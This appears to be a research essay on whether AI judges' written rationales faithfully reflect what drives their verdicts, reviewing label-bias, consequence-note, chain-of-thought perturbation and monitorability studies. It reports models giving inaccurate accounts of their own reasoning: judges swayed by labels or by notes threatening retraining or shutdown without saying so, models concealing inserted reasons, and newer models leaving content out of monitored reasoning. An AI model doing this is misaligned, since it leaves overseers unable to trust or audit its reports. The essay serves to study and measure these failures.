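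A judge's rate of mentioning a cue can be zero because the cue doesn't affect its verdicts. None of the six judges ever mentioned gender, and swapping the gender labels moved their choices by at most 6 points, in no consistent direction. An honest judge that ignored the author's gender would produce the same pattern. A label can also change what a judge writes without changing its verdict, and neither rate is designed to detect that.

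### What zero mentions can prove

Marioriyad and colleagues measured how often rationales acknowledged the label across all judgments, including those that would have come out the same under either labelling. In those cases, the label had no influence to report. An auditor needs to know how often rationales mention the label when it changed the verdict.

If no rationale mentions the label at all, then none of the rationales for changed verdicts does either, so the averaging does no harm. It still leaves the question of how many changed verdicts there were. Suppose a judge mentions the label with probability $p$ whenever the label has changed its verdict. The chance of seeing no mention in $n$ such cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest value of $p$ that would still produce this silence at least 5% of the time is

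$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

GPT-4o's shift of 30 points in response to the dates means that at least 30 verdicts changed. With $n = 30$, the formula gives an upper bound of 9.5%, so zero mentions is good evidence that the judge reports the date less than about one time in ten. GPT-4o also shifted by 6 points towards explanations labelled as human over those labelled as a language model's, again with no mentions. If only 6 verdicts changed, the bound is 39%, and a judge that mentioned the label a third of the time could well have produced the same result. The tightest bound, about 4%, comes from Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on the dated stories, at least 71 of which changed.

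The word "at least" is needed because Marioriyad and colleagues define the shift rate in two ways. Their methods section defines it as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels trade places. Their tables report a difference between two selection rates. If $a$ pairs flip towards the newer label and $b$ pairs flip towards the older one, out of $N$, the two quantities are

$$\text{share that flips} = \frac{a+b}{N}, \qquad \text{reported shift} = \frac{a-b}{N}$$

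In the second, flips in opposite directions cancel. GPT-4o's selection rates of 72% and 42% fit any number of flipped pairs from 30 to 86. More flips would only tighten the bound from the zeros, but the cancellation weakens the claim that ethnicity had no effect. Gemma's shift of 0 might mean that the labels never mattered, or that they flipped 20 pairs, ten in each direction.

Rates above zero are harder to interpret because the mentions may not come from the pairs whose verdicts flipped. Each result covers 200 rationales, from 100 pairs judged under two labellings. When Qwen3-235B judged stories with education labels, 26 rationales mentioned the label. At least 74 pairs flipped, which account for at least 148 rationales. Even if every mention came from a flipped pair, at most 18% of the rationales from flipped pairs mentioned the label, which is still strong evidence that the judge usually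 leaves it out when it changes the verdict. When the same judge compared dated explanations, 114 rationales mentioned the date, but as few as 32 pairs may have flipped. In that case, all the rationales from those pairs could have mentioned the date, or none of them, so the 57% average doesn't show how often the judge mentions the date when it changes the verdict.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) counts mentions of an irrelevant cue only in cases where the decision flipped, because including the rest "would dilute the signal". The models decided on loans, job interviews and university admissions. In one loan application, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Its stated reason for rejecting one version was the ratio of debt to income, and its stated reason for approving the other was that good credit outweighed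 the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, belonging to a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. Where the decision flipped, 12.4% of the responses counted as citing religion as a factor, and even a remark that religion was not a factor would have counted. Although the task was lending rather than grading answers, the model still gave a verdict with reasons on cases that differed by one irrelevant sentence.

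A model's average rate of mentioning a cue can be higher or lower than its rate in the cases where the cue changed its answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) inserted distractions into school maths problems and measured both rates. GPT-4o flagged the distraction in 13% of all its solutions, and in 21% of those where the distraction had turned a right answer into a wrong one. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were 75% and 56%. The 21% and 56% figures are based on only 19 and 18 failures, so they may be inaccurate. Getting enough cases takes either a strong cue or a great many trials.

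The instructions in the two label studies also made the judges less likely to mention the labels. They told the judge to consider correctness and clarity and to explain briefly why the chosen response was better. A date doesn't make a response better, so a judge following these instructions closely would have had little reason to mention it. The judge also had to write its verdict before its reason, which may encourage rationalisation. Judges in everyday use often get similar instructions, so engineers can still learn from the finding what to expect from such rationales. The finding doesn't show that the judges would have denied the labels' influence if asked.

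Most of the judges are also old. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 date from 2024, and several generations of models have replaced them. The studies establish that a judge can be strongly biased by a label and leave that label out of nearly every rationale, but they don't show how common this is among the judges developers use now.

### Telling the judge what its verdict will lead to

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave judges information about the consequences of the grading, rather than labels describing the answers. They collected 1,520 answers and kept them fixed. These included clearly safe answers, refusals, openly harmful answers and subtly harmful ones, such as an accurate account of dangerous chemical mixtures that left out the safety advice.

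Three judges rated every answer safe or unsafe under four sets of standing instructions, which made 18,240 judgments. One version told the judge only that it was a helpful AI assistant. The others added a note that models with low scores would undergo retraining, that such models would be shut down for good, or that models with high scores would go out to millions of users. For each note, the verdict shift is

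$$\Delta V = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(v_i^{\text{note}} - v_i^{\text{plain}}\right)$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if the judge calls answer $i$ unsafe and 0 if it calls it safe. A negative shift means more lenient judging.

The most striking result came from a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Under the plain instructions, it called 33.1% of the subtly harmful answers from HarmBench (a set of harmful requests) unsafe. After the note about deployment, it called 23.3% unsafe, a fall of 9.8 points. The note made the judge more lenient, though one would expect the prospect of millions of users to make it stricter. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training has made these models avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. But the plain instructions contained no extra note, so perhaps any paragraph marked as important context would have had the same effect. Testing a neutral note of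 similar length would have distinguished the two explanations.

The evidence that judges generally become more lenient is weaker than it first appears. Gupta and colleagues divided the results from HarmBench and WildGuard, another safety benchmark, into 72 combinations of judge, benchmark, type of answer and note. They report that 58 of these became more lenient or stayed the same, which would have a probability below one in a thousand if each were a coin toss. Their detailed tables show 56, and 10 of those did not change. Six of those ten involved refusals that one judge already never called unsafe, so it could not become more lenient. That leaves 46 combinations that became more lenient and 16 that became stricter. The imbalance is still large, but the 72 combinations are not independent, because the three notes were tested on the same answers and compared with the same baseline.

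Most of the effect comes from HarmBench, where 30 combinations fell and 3 rose. On WildGuard, 16 fell and 13 rose. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points towards leniency across both benchmarks, but averaging the figures in their detailed tables gives 0.3 to 2.6. They also selected five large shifts and applied McNemar's test, which compares how many verdicts switched in each direction on the same answers. All five were statistically significant. So the notes probably softened some verdicts, above all on HarmBench's subtly harmful answers, but the typical effect was small.

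Only the DeepSeek-R1 judge wrote out its reasoning before its verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of these reasoning traces for signs that the judge had considered the note, and reported finding none. This looks like better evidence than the label studies provide, because the judge had plenty of space to reason and had not yet given a verdict.

The search found no matches at all, which may mean that it didn't work properly on the text. It looked for words and phrases including "retrain", "shut down", "millions of users", "permanently", "production" and "consequence". Such a list will miss paraphrases, but it should also produce false alarms. When Sun and colleagues compared a keyword search with human labels on 50 solutions, all five disagreements were false alarms. The DeepSeek-R1 judge was reasoning about chemicals, crimes and other harmful requests, and it is hard to believe that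 neither "consequence" nor "production" appeared in thousands of such traces. Gupta and colleagues report no check on traces known to mention the note, and their tables list only about 3,460 judgments by this judge under the three notes.

Even if we accept the zero, the number of changed verdicts limits what we can conclude from it. In the case with the 9.8-point fall, a net of about 15 verdicts changed, so the formula gives a bound of 18%. This judge's net changes on both safety benchmarks total about 55 verdicts, which gives a bound of roughly 5%. These bounds are respectable for one judge and one kind of cue, provided that the search worked.

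### Judges that reason before they decide

Developers who use reasoning models as judges can fairly reply that such judges are less biased to begin with. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested the small model Qwen3 4B with its reasoning switched on and off. When they added several kinds of irrelevant information, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one answer, the verdict stayed the same about 91% of the time with reasoning and 85% without. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) likewise found that judges with strong reasoning, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, were less susceptible to many biases than judges without it.

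Recent models also resist some crude manipulations well. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) took the worse of two answers and added a note addressed to the evaluator at the end. The note reversed 2.3% of GPT-5.6's correct verdicts without reasoning and 1.1% with reasoning. For Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning, it reversed 0.4%. These judges gave a verdict and a probability without a rationale, so the experiment can't show whether they would have mentioned the note.

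The reply answers half of the problem. The damage that an auditor can't see is a product of two quantities, which Sun and colleagues write out for their maths problems:

$$\text{silent failures} = P(\text{cue changes the verdict}) \times \big(1 - P(\text{mention} \mid \text{cue changed the verdict})\big)$$

Reasoning reduces the first factor, but neither Jayarao and colleagues nor Subramanian measured the second. The reduction also varies by cue. When the cue was a label attributing an answer to a human expert or a named chatbot, the closest match to the source labels above, Qwen3 4B's consistency rose only from 91.2% to 93.2%. About one verdict in fifteen still changed, and nobody knows how many of the rationales for those verdicts gave the label as a reason.

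Even strong judges can be swayed by a cue that carries authority. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, that can run code, query databases and inspect files to check whether an AI agent has completed its task. Each judge assessed the same work with and without a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed it and reached the opposite verdict. With the note, the judges reversed up to 40% of the verdicts they had got right without it. The two Claude judges changed their verdicts more often when they had reached them after longer investigations.

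The judges often deferred to the expert even when they had better evidence. An expert's opinion is arguably relevant, so some deference would be defensible without such evidence. Brown and colleagues used another model to compare each flipped run with the same judge's run without the note. In 67% of the harmful flips by Sonnet and 75% of those by Opus, the judge had investigated, written down the correct conclusion, and then reversed it to agree with the expert. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly but still failed the agent. An auditor who read the whole record could catch this even if the judge never named the note as its reason, because the verdict contradicts the judge's own findings. The smaller judges would be harder to catch, since they more often invented evidence for the wrong verdict or stopped investigating at the first sign that seemed to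 support it.

How much an auditor can catch depends on whether they can read the judge's reasoning or only its explanation. In Young's experiment on hints, a keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers to the user. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. A judge's short explanation corresponds to those answers, so developers who keep the explanation but discard the reasoning may lose most of the mentions.

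## Is the verdict settled before the rationale is written?

A judge can write three careful paragraphs comparing two answers and then pick the one it would have picked without them, so even a complete record of its reasoning doesn't show whether the reasoning affected the verdict. Researchers test this by deleting the reasoning, cutting it short, planting an error in it or replacing it, and then checking whether the verdict changes.

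### What the order of writing rules out

Reasons written after a verdict can't have influenced it, while reasons written before it may or may not have. Let $x$ be the question and the answers under review, $r$ the rationale and $v$ the verdict. When the reasons come first, the probability of a particular rationale and verdict is

$$P(r \mid x)\,P(v \mid x, r)$$

If the second factor is the same for every possible rationale, the text has no effect on the verdict, even though it came first.

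A rationale can also affect the verdict and still reveal little about why the judge reached it. Suppose a judge picks answer A in 90 of 100 runs when it gives no reasons. When it writes its reasons first, it again picks A in 90 runs, each time after a rationale that favours A. But if we paste in a rationale that favours B, it picks B almost every time. The rationale affects the verdict, but the judge nearly always writes one that supports the answer it would have picked anyway, so reading it won't tell us why the judge favours that answer.

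An auditor therefore needs to know whether the verdict depends on the rationale, and whether the input had already determined which side the rationale would take. Replacing the rationale tests the first, and asking for a verdict without reasons tests the second. Mukherjee and Sitaram flipped verdicts by editing the middle layers of judges, but they intervened at the point where a judge gives its choice, so their results don't show whether the judge had chosen before writing the rationale.

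### Interfering with the text

| Test | What the tester does | If the verdict changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationale | Asks for the verdict alone | Writing reasons affects the outcome | The judge may not need its reasons |
| Truncation | Stops the rationale after one sentence, then two, and so on, and asks for the verdict each time | The missing sentences mattered | The missing sentences probably came too late to matter |
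| Planted error | Falsifies one sentence, lets the judge continue from there and asks for the verdict | The judge relied on that sentence | The judge ignored the error or silently corrected it |
| Swap | Inserts a rationale for the other answer | The verdict follows the text | The answers outweigh the text |

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced most of these tests. The swap suits judges well because the same model will readily write an argument for either answer, as Ye and colleagues found when they collected training data for Con-J.

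Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, the model wrote 100 samples of reasoning, which averaged four sentences. The researchers kept none of a sample, then its first sentence, then its first two, and so on, and asked for an answer each time. They summarised the results as the area over a curve:

$$\text{AOC} = 1 - \int_0^1 m(t)\,dt$$

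where $m(t)$ is the share of answers that match the original when the model sees only a fraction $t$ of the reasoning. An AOC of 0 means that cutting the reasoning never changed an answer, and 0.44 means that it changed 44% of answers, averaged over the places where they cut.

The researchers planted an error by having another model write a false version of one sentence in the assistant's reasoning, and the assistant continued from there. In one algebra question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four. The original reasoning multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the false sentence changed 24% to 20%, the assistant clearly used it, because it calculated 6%. That was not among the options, and the assistant chose 4.67%.

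| Questions | AOC, truncation | AOC, planted error | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra questions, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Lanham and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that a model relies on its written steps when it can't do the task without them. But a model can rely on the steps without benefiting much from them. The logic answers depended heavily on the reasoning, yet it improved accuracy by only one point, and on HellaSwag it made the model less accurate.

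Two further tests checked whether the gains came from something other than the meaning of the text. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots brought no improvement, so extra computing time alone did not explain the gains. Accuracy stayed similar when another model paraphrased the reasoning, which makes it unlikely that the original wording carried hidden information.

A changed answer in these tests may partly reflect confusion, because a model rarely sees half an argument or a row of dots in training. A judge also changes some verdicts from one run to the next, so a tester needs to compare the edited version with an unedited rerun. Lanham and colleagues present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, not as proof that the reasoning is faithful.

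### Taking away a judge's reasons

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, ran the no-rationale test on 13 judges. They collected 650 questions with six answers each, which gives 15 pairs per question, and had each judge compare every pair in both orders. Six models of very different ability wrote the answers in the easy set, while Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard set. The hard set is closer to how judges are used in training, where they rank several answers from the same policy.

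In the main experiment, the judges explained themselves before giving a verdict. In the follow-up, the instructions told them to output the verdict and nothing else. The measure was the share of pairs on which a judge contradicted itself after the answers traded places. These are some of the results on the hard set:

| Judge | Inconsistent pairs with a rationale | Inconsistent pairs without | Relative change |
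|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 41.3% | 64.9% | +57% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 41.5% | 55.0% | +33% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 46.4% | 55.9% | +20% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 43.6% | 44.7% | +3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 24.4% | −2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.2% | 41.7% | −17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.7% | 34.9% | −25% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need to write out their reasons to stay consistent, while some of the strongest do as well or better without them. This pattern has exceptions. GPT-4o mini was one of the least consistent judges with a rationale but improved without one. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model than Qwen3-30B, hardly changed. On the easy set, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent without a rationale, and the three that improved (DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini) also improved on the hard set. Whether a rationale makes a judge more consistent may depend more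 on the particular model than on its general strength.

Writing a rationale clearly affects some judges' verdicts. Without rationales, the share of hard pairs with inconsistent verdicts rose by 23.6 percentage points for Qwen3-30B, so at least one of the two verdicts must have changed on at least 23.6% of hard pairs. The share fell by 11.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, so verdicts must have changed on at least 11.8% of them. Feng and colleagues also checked how often the answer a judge preferred in a pair got the higher score when the judge scored the two separately. Without rationales, this agreement on hard pairs fell from 29% to 18% for Qwen3-30B and rose from 20% to 30% for DeepSeek-V3.

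The small changes are harder to interpret. A judge could be equally consistent with and without a rationale but reach opposite verdicts in the two conditions on many pairs, so the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't show that its verdicts stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model and was instructed only to leave out its explanation, so it may have reasoned privately in both conditions.

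Consistency also doesn't measure accuracy. A judge that always chose the longer answer would choose the same one after the order was swapped, whether or not it was better. Across the 13 judges, the less consistent ones made more errors on questions with known correct preferences, but this doesn't show that a rationale that makes a judge more consistent also makes it more accurate.

Even a large change does not test whether the reasons in the rationale drive the verdict. Writing about both answers might make a judge more consistent by making it compare them point by point, or by giving it more steps to process them. The judge that picked the long answer about Canberra might well be more consistent after writing that A names the right city, even if length still decided its choice. In DeepSeek-V3's case, perhaps an early remark in favour of whichever answer came first carried through to the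 verdict. The rationale would then be both a cause of the verdict and a source of error. Testing whether the stated reasons drive the verdict still requires changing the features they name, or the ones they leave out, and running the judge again.

### The private trace and the later explanation

A judge built on a reasoning model writes a long private trace before giving its verdict and a short explanation, and it can draw on that trace in the explanation. This raises the separate questions of whether the trace affects the verdict and whether the explanation reports the trace accurately.

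Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, though not on judges. They gave three reasoning models 50 requests for lists in which one item almost always appeared, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a thought, written as if the model had produced it, at the start of the model's private trace and let the model continue.

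Half of the inserted thoughts gave an extreme reason, such as avoiding Einstein because he was human and the model hated humans. The rest gave a plausible one, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had exploited Einstein's name. The models produced 100 answers per request under each condition. The researchers then asked why the item was missing and counted a reply as disclosure only if it gave the inserted reason as the model's own.

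| Model | Lists with the expected item: no insertion | Extreme reason | Plausible reason | Disclosure: extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The traces plainly influenced the answers, but most explanations left out the inserted reason and gave a respectable one instead, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. One reply did disclose the inserted reason, describing an irrational instruction in a private section that the user couldn't see. So in that conversation, at least, the model could still draw on the trace when it explained its answer.

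The rates are uncertain because Hao and colleagues describe the follow-up in two ways. According to one passage, they questioned a model only if it had left the item out. According to another, they questioned it after all 30,000 insertions, including those where Einstein was still on the list and there was nothing to explain. If the second description is right, the rates understate disclosure. For DeepSeek-R1 with plausible reasons, the true rate among changed lists could be as high as 63% (35.3/56.4). With extreme reasons, it could be at most 7% (5.1/73.6), so the main finding for those reasons still holds.

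It is less clear how far the finding applies to judges. The researchers wrote the decisive thought themselves, and developers train models not to express hatred of humans, so it isn't surprising that the models avoided repeating it. A judge's own thought that an answer looks longer and therefore more thorough is far milder. The results for plausible reasons are a better comparison, but they range from 14.2% to 70.9% across models, and from 16% to 99% across requests for Qwen3-235B alone. An engineer therefore can't assume either that a judge's explanation reflects the reasoning in its trace or that it doesn't.

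Hao and colleagues left out closed models because the developers don't give outsiders access to the private traces. A customer who uses such a model as a judge can delete or replace the explanation but can't run these tests on the trace, which is more likely to have affected the verdict.

### How an influential rationale can mislead

Suppose a judge passes every test so far: its verdict changes when we remove, falsify or replace the rationale. The rationale can still hide a bias. For a judge that gives its reasons first, the probability of choosing A is a sum over all the rationales it might write:

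$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(A \mid x, r)$$

An irrelevant feature of the answers can affect the verdict by changing which rationale the judge writes, or by changing the verdict the judge reaches after a given rationale.

A hypothetical judge compares two answers about treating a minor burn. Answer A explains how to dress the burn but gives a cooling time of two minutes, which is too short. Answer B gives the right cooling time but leaves out dressings. If A has headings, the judge writes that only A covers dressings, and picks A. If the headings are in B instead, it writes that only B gives the right cooling time, and picks B. Both rationales are true and support their verdicts, so checking their facts would find no errors. But the headings determined which point the judge mentioned, and therefore which answer it picked.

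Something similar happened in the loan case that Arcuschin and colleagues describe, where the model stressed debt in one version of the application and good credit in the other. Feng and colleagues also found signs that judges adapt their criteria to the answers they are comparing. When a judge wrote one set of criteria per question and used it for every pair of answers, its inconsistency fell by 16%. Procedures that make a judge commit to its evidence or criteria first are partly meant to prevent this kind of selection.

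A feature that the rationale never mentions can also affect the verdict directly, alongside the rationale. Suppose a judge picks A only if A collects at least 1.5 points, with 1 point for a favourable rationale and 1 for headings. With both, A wins. Swapping the rationale makes A lose, so a tester would correctly conclude that the verdict depends on the stated reasons. But removing the headings would also make A lose, and the rationale never mentions them. To detect this, the tester can keep the original rationale word for word, remove the headings from the answer and ask for the verdict again. If the verdict changes, the headings affected it independently of the rationale. This test wouldn't expose the judge in the burn example, because that judge's bias affects the verdict through the rationale, which the test keeps fixed. The tester would have to let that judge write a new rationale after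 each edit.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that swayed the answer. One of its tests replaces such reasoning with three dots and classes the reasoning as faithful if the answer then changes. The paper is right that an omission doesn't make the rest of the text false or without influence, and no short rationale could list everything that affected a verdict. But the test measures whether the text influenced the answer, and the judge in the burn example could pass it even though its rationales never mention the headings, which matter most to someone looking for a reward exploit.

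### Newer models need the text less

Lanham and colleagues found that a model's answers depended most on its written reasoning when the model did poorly without that reasoning. They also found that larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most tasks. If both patterns still hold, rationales should matter less to verdicts as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, which they have recently done very quickly.

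Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how hard a task a model can do without writing any steps, based on how long the task takes a person. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on tasks of about three minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that newer model at 15 to 40 minutes, a rough estimate because the model solved nearly everything in the test suite. The same researchers had earlier predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

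The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports a broader decline in several of the properties that let people or other models oversee an AI system (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected. According to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing any steps, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best model tested before it. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no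 figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what gives models these two abilities. Models reason better without written steps when initial training makes them better at predicting text, or when their architecture is changed in certain ways. Reinforcement learning (training on rewards) and training on text written by other models can increase their control over what their reasoning contains. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how well people can monitor a model, but concludes that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models improve. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had presented models' lack of control over their reasoning as reassuring.

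Written reasoning is still informative. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that read a model's reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer also tended to be easier to monitor.

Extending these trends to judges is an inference, but timings of human graders give it some support. Feng and colleagues found that graduate-level researchers comparing pairs of answers took an average of 7.3 minutes per easy pair and 10.4 minutes per hard one. Both times are well above the three minutes estimated for GPT-5.5 but below the 15 to 40 minutes estimated for GPT-6 Astra. If grading resembles the tasks behind those estimates, a judge built on the newer model could often reach a verdict before writing anything. The comparison is loose, since people spend much of their time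 reading, and a model that can decide silently doesn't necessarily do so. But it does weaken the argument that a judge's rationale must show its real reasoning because the judge couldn't decide without writing it out. Evidence that an older judge relied on its rationale shouldn't be applied to its successor without repeating the tests.

Greater control over written reasoning could cause a different problem by hiding a judge's biases, though this is also an inference. Instructions to judges often warn against known biases. The judges in Feng and colleagues' study, for example, were told not to let length influence them. A judge with little control over its reasoning might still write that the longer answer seems more thorough, which would alert a reader to the bias. One with more control could respond to the instruction by leaving length out of its rationale, even though length still affected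 its verdict. An auditor would then have to change the length of an answer and rerun the judge to find the bias.

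## Does training a judge on correct verdicts keep its reasons sound?

Developers often train generative judges on pairs of answers that people have compared. The judge writes a rationale and a verdict, and earns a reward if the verdict matches the human choice, regardless of the rationale. This outcome-only training makes judges more accurate, but several studies found that it also made their reasons worse. Some developers now reward the reasons too, usually for resembling the ones people gave.

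### A verdict is easy to guess

Call a rationale sound if it correctly identifies what makes one answer better than the other. Suppose 40% of a judge's rationales are sound and always lead to the right verdict, and the other 60% end in a guess. Half of the guesses are right, so the judge is right 70% of the time, and the share of its correct verdicts that rest on unsound rationales is

$$\frac{0.3}{0.4 + 0.3} = 0.43$$

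If the task were a maths problem with 1,000 equally likely answers, the same guessing would produce only about 0.15% of the correct results.

Training rewards the lucky rationales as much as the sound ones. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the judge attempt each comparison several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. In ten attempts by this judge, four would typically be sound, three lucky and three wrong, for an average reward of 0.7. The seven correct attempts each score 0.3 above the average, so the algorithm makes everything in them more likely, including the bad reasons in the lucky ones.

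Guessing by itself doesn't push the judge towards bad reasons, though. Taken together, the six unsound attempts score 0.2 below the average, so training still favours sound reasons, but the signal is noisy. The greater danger is a shortcut, such as picking the longer answer, that matches the human choice as often as careful checking does, because the reward then no longer favours checking. Surface form alone matched 55% to 67% of the labels in the four public sets described earlier, and careful checking won't match every label either, because people disagree.

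Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often judges reach the correct verdict with a flawed rationale. They used HelpSteer3, a public set of comparisons in which people explained their choices, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro check whether each judge's main criticisms resembled the human ones. Among correct verdicts, the rationale failed this check 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. In one example, a judge chose the better of two answers about the French Revolution but called both factually correct and praised the winner's structure. The human critic had chosen the same answer because the other contained historical errors.

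On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare. The contrast fits the argument about guessing, but the judges' rationales were checked more strictly. A maths solution passed if its reasoning was valid, while a judge's rationale had to resemble what a particular person wrote, so a judge that found a different real fault would fail.

Wang, Wang and colleagues compared rationales with human critiques because models checked the rationales more accurately that way. They labelled 49 rationales as correct or incorrect by hand and asked three models to do the same. Without the human critique, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 36 right, GPT-5 mini 24 and GPT-4o mini 13. When the models compared the main points of each rationale with those of the human critique, they got 45, 42 and 36 right. The sample is small, but it suggests that even capable models can be poor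 at checking a judge's reasons unaided.

### Counting the human reasons a judge recovers

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured the same thing in finer detail. They took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 split the human comments on each one into three to seven separate points, keeping only specific faults that the comments supported. The judge under test listed five reasons in order of importance before giving its verdict.

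Another model matched the two lists, scoring each match from 0 to 1. Each of the judge's reasons could match only one human point, so a broad remark couldn't earn credit for several. Rationale consistency is the average share of human points that a judge recovers:

$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{H_k}$$

where $S_k$ is the highest total score that one-to-one matching allows for comparison $k$, and $H_k$ is the number of human points.

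In one comparison, a user asked for advertisements for a product called Tips that would convey the idea of playing your game in advance and stay within a "count limit" of 100. The human experts preferred answer B. They noted that answer A left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the limit, and that B left out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. The larger model noted that at least two of A's advertisements were 110 to 120 characters long, that A never named the product, and that B omitted the "in advance" wording. It recovered three of the four points, for a score of 0.75. The smaller model praised B for its labels, its emoji and a heading that read "Under 100 Characters". It accepted B's claim about its own length without checking either answer, and it scored 0.

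Among the 19 models, o3-mini recovered almost 50% fewer of the points people made than o3 did, despite similar accuracy, and even the best models scored only around 0.4. That score may still be reasonable, since a second person explaining the same choice wouldn't make all the same points either. The measure is fairly stable. Scores were nearly identical whichever of two models did the matching, and the ranking of judges was similar on 207 creative-writing comparisons annotated by other people.

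Wang, Liu and colleagues call correct verdicts with the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but the term usually means something stronger. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to describe a model that has its own goal, understands that it is in training, and behaves as its developers want so that they won't change that goal. Nothing in the o3-mini example suggests such a plan. The model may have just skipped counting the characters.

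### What happened to the reasons during training

Wang, Liu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as a judge, rewarding it only for correct verdicts. Its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 on HelpSteer3 and from 0.24 to 0.17 on creative writing. The share of its reasons that cited specific evidence, such as the location of an error, fell from 94% to 45%. The other 55% named a standard without locating the problem ("the code has a logical error") or made a general remark, such as that one answer was more detailed.

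DeepSeek-R1 labelled the flaws in each reason. Praise for one answer with no comparison to the other rose from 18% to 62% of reasons, remarks purely about style from 4% to 26%, and claims that nobody could check against the answers from 2% to 21%. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the model often picks the winner first and then praises it. Such a judge would write one-sided praise, but so would a judge that compared the answers carefully and reported only its conclusion. Asking for verdicts without rationales, or swapping the rationales, would help distinguish the two kinds of judge.

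Two other groups ran similar comparisons. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained judges that list criteria, decide which answer wins on each, and then give an overall verdict. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, had Gemini 3 Pro check whether rationales for correct verdicts identified the same decisive points as a reference rationale. In this table, higher is better, and all results except those for creative writing come from HelpSteer3.

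| Study | What it measured | Before | After outcome-only training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Human points recovered | 25% | 21% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Human points recovered, creative writing | 24% | 17% |
| Chen, Zhao and colleagues | Agreement of the criteria with human ones | 30% | 27% |
| Chen, Zhao and colleagues | Correct decisions on the matching criteria | 59% | 54% |
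| Lai and colleagues, 14B judge | Correct verdicts with a matching rationale | 60% | 53% |
| Lai and colleagues, 8B judge | Correct verdicts with a matching rationale | 54% | 55% |

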